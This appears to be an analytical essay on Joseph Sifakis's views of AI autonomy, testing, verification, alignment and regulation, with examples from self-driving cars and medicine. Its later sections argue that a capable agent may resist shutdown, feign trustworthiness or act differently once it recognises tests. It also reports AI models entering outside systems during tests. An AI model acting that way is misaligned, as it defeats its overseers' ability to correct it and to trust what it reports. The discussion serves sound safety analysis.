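A government that wants fewer false tax returns can change the legal scale by raising the fine or the chance of detection. Schools and public figures can change the moral scale by persuading people that tax fraud cheats their neighbours. In his Heraklion speech, Sifakis said that even the most perfect legal system fails unless people freely follow moral rules. The tax example partly supports him, because most people pay even though tax offices audit far fewer than 29% of returns. But employers also report wages directly, which leaves many employees with little income they could hide.

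Institutions also influence what people accept as true or safe. Most people can't judge a toaster's wiring, but they trust it because experts set standards and independent bodies enforce them. In his July 2023 talk, Sifakis complained that AI falls largely outside this system, and that American authorities let the makers of autonomous cars and medical devices certify their own products. However, American carmakers have certified ordinary cars themselves since the 1960s, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. Autonomous cars are new in that software does the driving, which the old standards left to a licensed human.

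This account does more to explain how shared values hold a society together than whether those values are good. A society that rewards people for informing on their neighbours may be quite cohesive. Anyone who builds shared values into a machine therefore has to choose which ones to include, and an institution's support for a value is not a sufficient reason to include it.

### Two conditions for handing over decisions

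In both of his 2023 Vienna talks, Sifakis set two conditions for letting machines make decisions. People should be sure that the system uses reliable information in an unbiased and neutral way, and that the gain in performance justifies the loss of human control.

Anti-lock brakes meet both conditions easily. Sensors measure the speed of each wheel, and the system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, which no driver can do. A program that decides who gets bail is a much harder case. Police records show arrests rather than crimes, so the same behaviour leaves a longer record in a heavily policed district. A program that relied on these records would fail the requirement of unbiased information, even if its calculations were accurate.

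It is less clear how much performance should be enough. In the 2026 paper, Sifakis asks for a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*). For λ = 10⁻⁸, that chance falls to 5% only after about 300 million hours. To be 95% confident from testing alone that its cars met this rate, a company would have to run 1,000 of them day and night for about 34 years without a failure.

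Human drivers do not come close to this standard. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, which at 30 miles an hour is about four deaths per ten million hours. Even if only deaths count as failures, that is about 40 times Sifakis's rate. A car could drive at least as well as a human, and so pass his replacement test, but still fall far short of his engineering standard. If the aim is to save lives soon, the replacement test seems the better guide, because people would keep driving while cars were being improved to reach 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

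Keeping a human in charge is not always safer. In 2018 Sifakis thought partial autonomy was the realistic choice for critical systems. By 2023 he was warning that a human supervisor may not have time to take over from an autopilot, and may cause an accident by overriding it at the wrong moment. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to put down a phone and understand the situation travels about 150 metres in that time. The trade-off between performance and control is therefore not smooth, because splitting control between a driver and an autopilot can be more dangerous than giving either one full control.

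### Hypothetical and real risks

The book divides the risks of AI into hypothetical and real ones. Its table of contents lists the real risks as unemployment; security, safety and risk management; and technological dependency. It gives no examples of hypothetical ones, but Sifakis's talks from the same period suggest he meant machines that outgrow people and rule them.

Two months after the book came out, Sifakis complained in Heraklion that famous people such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates were overstating the danger from computers. He thought they were making a self-fulfilling prophecy instead of discussing how societies could prevent harm. A year later he said the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence, and perhaps keep people as pets, was a mythology.

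He gives two reasons. The first is that he doubts machines can surpass their creators, a doubt that the proofs of 2026 have weakened. The second is that such talk distracts people from real problems and from their own responsibility. That may be true, but the danger could still exist. The philosopher Michael Wheeler draws a more careful distinction in *Autonomy*. He asks what a machine would need to have the kind of autonomy that the superintelligence scenario assumes, and suggests that a different class of autonomous systems is arguably the more pressing concern.

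Sifakis does take seriously one way that people could become subject to their machines. He said in Heraklion that this could happen because they can't manage the complexity, or out of mental laziness and a wish to escape the burden of choosing. He repeated the warning in both 2023 talks, and in July he called the prospect catastrophic for humanity. He said that levers made muscle less necessary, but that losing the skill to produce knowledge and act responsibly would be far worse.

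This can happen without any machine seeking power. Suppose a hospital lets software set its staff rotas, and after ten years nobody remembers how to draw one up. The managers could still switch the software off, but the wards would then have no nurses scheduled. Sifakis worries about people giving control away and dismisses the idea that machines might take it, though the difference may be small for people who have lost control.

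In November 2023 he also distinguished technology risk, which comes from a system failing to meet its technical requirements, from the risk of people misusing the system. For example, engineers may be unable to stop a language model from producing deepfakes, but a law can forbid people to make them. He said AI itself was not a threat and compared it to atomic energy, which can supply electricity or destroy humanity.

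### The real risks in 2026

Unemployment has become a more plausible risk since the book was published. In "1m+ missing jobs", Axios (November 2026) reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Unexpectedly, the gap came from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

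The analysis points to AI as a possible cause, but caution is sensible. The fall began only months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised their work around AI and interest rates had risen sharply. Some companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. But if AI caused much of the gap, unemployment and dependency are closely connected, because people who are not hired for junior jobs do not become the experts who could check the machines.

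More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

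The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because doctors may find more growths when the AI is on. But the fall is close to what Sifakis feared, and it apparently happened within months. The loss matters most when the system fails or when someone has to judge whether its answer is right.

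In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during tests, and it judged their behaviour misaligned. These incidents don't fit well into Sifakis's division. They are real safety failures, but they also involve machines acting against their makers' intentions, which is the central worry in the scenario he seems to call hypothetical.

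### The case for taking loss of control seriously

The strongest argument can start from Sifakis's own description of an autonomous agent, which the 2026 paper requires to look after itself. The agent must secure its energy supply, detect intruders, and act to regain others' trust when it loses it. These requirements are sensible for a delivery robot, but a more capable agent that treats staying in operation as necessary for its mission also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and to appear trustworthy whether or not it is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

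Designers can add a rule against resisting shutdown. But Sifakis insists that nobody can currently verify a neural network, so they could only test whether the agent obeys the rule, and an agent that recognised the tests might behave differently elsewhere. Competing companies also have an incentive to hand over decisions before they have met either of his conditions. These risks exist even if no machine surpasses people in every respect, because it might be enough for many copies to act faster than anyone can follow. People might not get a second chance to correct the mistake.

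Judging from his talks and the 2026 paper, Sifakis would probably reply that designers choose what an agent looks after and can leave out anything dangerous. He would probably consider a machine that resisted its operators a badly engineered product, and blame the people who released it without proper evidence. He would probably add that talk of inevitable domination gives those people an excuse. He might also point out that current agents are weak. The 2026 paper describes them as able to reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document but unable to cope with the physical world.

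That description understates what agents can do on a computer. METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That success rate supports Sifakis's complaint about reliability, but an unreliable agent with access to important systems can do a lot of damage.

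By Sifakis's own engineering standards, loss of control is a real risk that belongs under security, safety and risk management. He would be right about who is to blame, but a risk isn't hypothetical just because someone would be to blame for it. If a dam bursts because its builders skipped the inspections, the builders are responsible, but the people downstream still had good reason to worry beforehand.

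## How was the book received, and how did Sifakis develop its argument?

Hardly anyone seems to have criticised the book in print, and most of the later work on its argument has come from Sifakis himself. Akash Deshpande reviewed it favourably in SIAM News, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Deshpande found in it "a valuable framework that is rooted in the philosophy of science and society", in a sentence the publisher quotes on the book's sales page.

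Ordinary readers wrote little about it either. LibraryThing had no reviews of the book in June 2024, two years after publication. Douban, a Chinese site where readers discuss books, had two reviews. One summarised the thesis that knowledge is separate from physical things. The other checked the Chinese translation against the English and picked out a sentence in which Sifakis calls scientific progress useless, or even dangerous, for societies "unworthy of managing and directing it". The translator described these societies as beyond saving, which loses part of Sifakis's meaning. A society unfit to direct its technology can improve, and Sifakis gives institutions a large part in helping it do so.

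### The replacement test

In *Testing System Intelligence*, a 2023 paper that cites the book for its account of agents and values, Sifakis described a replacement test for comparing people and machines, which an engineer could in principle run. One system passes if it can take another's place at a task. The Turing test is the special case in which the task is conversation. Sifakis and the Israeli computer scientist David Harel had first proposed the replacement test in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. The slides for Sifakis's talk *AI Today and Tomorrow* give an example in each direction. A machine is as intelligent as a driver if it can replace the driver, and a person is as intelligent as a janitor robot if the person can replace the robot and meet the same cleaning criteria.

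The formal version needs a few symbols. Let *t* be a test case, such as a child stepping into a wet road. *C* is the context, meaning the roads, signals and conditions in which both systems work. C[S](t) is what system S does in case *t*, and P(t, C[S](t)) is true if that counts as a success. Then S1 can replace S2 if, for every case *t*,

P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

In other words, S1 must succeed wherever S2 succeeds, and may fail only where S2 fails too.

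Sifakis describes this as S1 being at least as successful as S2, but the formula is much stricter than a comparison of scores. Suppose a machine passes 99 of 100 test cases and a human driver passes 95. If the machine's one failure is a case that the human passes, the machine cannot replace the human. The human cannot replace the machine either, because the human fails five cases that the machine passes.

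If the machine's one failure is instead among the five cases the human fails, the scores stay the same but the machine passes the test. A much weaker machine that passed only the same 95 cases as the human would also pass the test. The test can therefore accept a worse driver than one it rejects.

Taken literally, the formula would also stop people from replacing each other. No two drivers make exactly the same mistakes, so hardly any driver could take over from another. The same driver may also pass a case one day and fail it another, whereas the formula allows only one outcome per case. A probabilistic version would fix this by requiring S1's chance of success to be at least as high as S2's in every case. But it would still reject a machine that was slightly worse in one rare case and far better in all the others.

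The formula becomes a comparison of averages if a case is defined broadly enough. If one case is a whole year of a city's taxi traffic, and success means staying below a set number of injuries, a machine with the better overall record passes. Sifakis uses the strict version, in which each driving case is an individual scenario with a starting position, a speed and a destination.

He also extends the test to groups. Self-driving cars that could each replace a human driver might still be unable to replace human drivers as a group. For example, two very cautious cars that meet in a narrow lane might each wait for the other to go first, whereas one human driver would wave the other through. To detect this kind of failure, the success criterion has to cover congestion as well as collisions.

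The definition makes intelligence relative to a task. By this standard, a thermostat is as intelligent as a person whose only job is to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. Sifakis accepts such results because he thinks it is meaningless to call one system smarter than another without naming the task and the criteria for success. That is a sensible rule for engineers, though most people would say the definition measures competence rather than intelligence.

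### Waymo's record

In slides from 2023, Sifakis pointed out that the car industry had drastically revised its optimistic forecasts for self-driving cars. Waymo's robotaxis now give more than half a million rides a week, and their record shows that a system can be safe on average and still be far from able to replace a human driver in every case.

Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for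 the second time in 2026.

Nearly every human driver knows to stay behind a police car that is holding back traffic. The machine failed in a case where people almost always succeed, so by Sifakis's formula Waymo's cars cannot yet replace human drivers on freeways, however well they perform on average. Sifakis described this pattern three weeks before the ban, in an interview that Wu Yuli (2026) published as *图灵奖得主希发基思* ("Turing Award Winner Sifakis"). He said that automated cars may handle situations that people find hard and then cope badly with easy ones, which confuses and annoys everyone else on the road.

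The average seems the better standard for deciding whether to allow the cars at all. If Waymo's figure is right, keeping human drivers until the cars match them in every case would mean more than five injury crashes for each one the cars would have had. The case-by-case standard is more useful for finding what to fix and where to restrict the cars in the meantime. California in effect applied such a restriction when it removed freeways from the context *C* and left the cars on city streets.

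Single failures also matter more in a fleet than among human drivers, because cars that run the same software can all misread a road closure on the same day, while a person who misreads one is usually alone in the mistake.

Xiao Yisi (2026) reports in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A Conversation with Turing Award Winner Sifakis") that Sifakis dismissed American claims of 10 to 11 billion accident-free miles in simulation. He argued that a simulated mile is evidence only if the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, the road conditions and the configuration of the car. Waymo's cars drove their 270 million miles on real roads, so this objection does not apply to them, but Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and Sifakis also complains that American manufacturers publish their own safety statistics. The distance is also too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because at the American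 average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance.

### Why engineers can test neural networks but not verify them

Engineers can prove by verification, but not by testing, that a system never reaches a dangerous state. Sifakis argues that they can currently test neural networks but not verify them.

A network's owner knows every weight in it and can calculate its output for any given input, but it is difficult to prove something about all inputs at once. In many networks, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so it is either off or on. A proof may have to deal with every pattern of off and on, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

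In *Reluplex* (2017), which Sifakis cites, Guy Katz and colleagues nonetheless verified some properties of networks with 300 such units. The networks produced collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Their program could rule out huge numbers of patterns without examining each one. Sifakis therefore overstates the problem when he writes that nobody can currently validate neural networks by reasoning, though he is right about large networks, which have billions of weights.

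Besides size, another obstacle is that some properties can't be stated precisely enough to prove, however much computing power is available. The aircraft networks took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the researchers could write down exactly what they wanted to prove. But nobody can write a formula that is true of every image of a stop sign and of no other image. Sifakis notes that nobody can even specify precisely how a chatbot's answer must relate to the question to be correct.

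Testing alone would also require about 300 million hours without a failure to show that a system meets Sifakis's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million miles come to 13.5 million hours, less than a twentieth of that. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever engineers change the software, because they are then testing a different system. Sifakis takes the general point from Ricky Butler and George Finelli, who argued in 1993 that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software to this level.

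Testers normally save effort by choosing cases that stand for many others. Researchers in a vaccine trial, for example, recruit people of different ages and states of health instead of vaccinating the whole population, and they expect another sample chosen in the same way to give similar results. Sifakis makes this expectation a formal requirement that two sets of tests should yield similar scores if they explore a system's behaviour equally well.

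Neural networks can violate this requirement. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person notices, and the network may then label it a dog. A tester who had tried only the original would have wrongly expected the network to label the copy correctly too. Sifakis thinks testers could relax the requirement if they found statistical criteria for when such anomalies occur. For self-driving cars, they would also need a theory of which scenarios cover the dangers of real roads, and he says they do not have one. His table of the evidence that tests can provide for different systems lists "No objective evidence" for ChatGPT.

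As a fallback, Sifakis considers examining machines the way people examine students. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and doesn't see most of the situations the learner will face on the road. The test works tolerably well because the examiner can assume that the learner has common sense and wants to stay alive. Sifakis doubts that people can safely generalize from a neural network's test results in the same way, because its answers can change when someone slightly rewords the question.

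Looking inside the network may help. In 2023 Sifakis wrote that engineers could apply only black-box testing to neural networks, which uses nothing but inputs and outputs. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in "Interpretability team priorities update", reported that Anthropic's team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and was turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. So far this supports Sifakis's view. But the team is making progress at translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools. Engineers who use these tools are no longer limited to black-box testing, but they still aren't verifying the network, and the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

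### Is AI alignment "completely unfounded"?

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In the 2023 paper, Sifakis calls alignment with human values "completely unfounded". He argues that anyone who attributes a property to a system must define it rigorously and say what observation would refute the claim. In his view, nobody can do this for human values as a whole, because nobody understands how human volition arises or how people weigh their many changing goals. He specifically criticises a 2018 proposal by Peter Vamplew and colleagues to treat alignment as optimising several objectives at once, and wants its supporters to show that such a method can capture how people decide.

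This is a good objection to any company that promises a machine with human values, but much alignment research has a more modest aim. For example, researchers can measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They can ask a model 1,000 factual questions, ask them again while confidently suggesting a wrong answer, and count how many correct answers change. If retraining reduces that count from 300 to 30, the model has improved in a way that others can check, without anyone needing a theory of the human will. Sifakis accepts similar reasoning about vaccines. He counts a well-designed trial as statistical evidence even though researchers have no detailed model of how a whole population will respond.

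Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) did similar work on a larger scale in "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures". AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Such work clearly has a basis, although it covers only failures that people already know how to measure.

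Sifakis can still say that reducing known failures doesn't establish that a model has no others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR (October 2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Researchers can test whether a model is sycophantic, but on Sifakis's own account of testing they can only refute the claim that it will never act against its users, because that claim covers every possible case.

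Sifakis has since moved closer to the people he criticised. His 2026 paper on autonomous systems gives artificial agents explicit norms and value systems. He would presumably say the difference is that engineers can state a norm precisely and check whether an agent obeys it, while nobody can do this for human values in general. But many alignment researchers would be glad to have norms they could check, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

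### Responsibility instead of a slowdown

Sifakis's statements in 2026 are mostly about who should control AI and who should be accountable for it. In July he told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that today's systems leave users little choice but to accept or reject an answer. He wants collaborative AI that explains its advice clearly. For instance, a doctor who learns that a program based its recommendation on a blood test can point out that the test is six months old. He also attacked technological determinism, by which he meant the belief that machines will inevitably prevail and that people must adapt to them. He thinks the main obstacle to spreading the benefits of AI is that countries have not agreed on common standards for managing its risks.

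By October he was conceding more about what machines can do. He told Wu that groups of AI agents might find weaknesses in complex digital infrastructure better than people working without them, and that the risk to cybersecurity deserved attention. He also suspected AI companies of showing off these abilities to pressure governments and the public, which he described as a form of coercion. Companies may well gain from looking powerful, but their demonstrations can still be accurate. If an agent finds a real security flaw in a bank's software, the bank has to fix it whatever the company's motive for publishing.

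Sifakis rejects calls to slow AI down for safety's sake. He thinks the real problem is responsibility. The law can punish a person who breaks into a computer, and he argues that developers should not escape blame by saying that their system acted on its own or was too clever to predict. He wants independent regulators and objects to evaluation bodies that AI companies set up to judge their own products.

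China is considering a rule of this kind for cars. According to Xiao, a draft revision of its road traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is on. Such a rule suits a robotaxi that runs a red light, because the harm is limited and the company can pay, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe. If a company worth $20 billion takes a risk that could cost other people $200 billion, its owners can lose only a tenth of that amount.

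Sifakis supports the obvious remedy of requiring evidence of safety before release, since he says that nobody should use a system that is not safe enough. In practice, this would slow companies down, because they would have to wait until they had the evidence. He told Xiao that China's rules and compliance tests might slow the technology but would still be an advantage in the long run. He therefore accepts delay that comes from enforcing a standard, though he objects to slowing down as a goal in itself.

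Sifakis now has a commercial interest in the subject. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. He gave both October interviews around the launch of one of its research projects. These ties are a reason for some caution when he compares Chinese regulation favourably with American. But his main claim does little to promote robotaxis. He said that without criteria for what tests must cover, nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

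In the CaoCao project, Sifakis tries to make the problem smaller by dividing driving into about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify one at a time before they check the combinations. The combinations are harder because 15 manoeuvres make 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, before accounting for variations in weather or traffic. CaoCao is starting with pick-up and drop-off points, and plans to check its simulations against tests with real cars. Even there, a car that can stop and pull away safely must also cope with a passenger who turns back for a forgotten bag just as the car begins to move.
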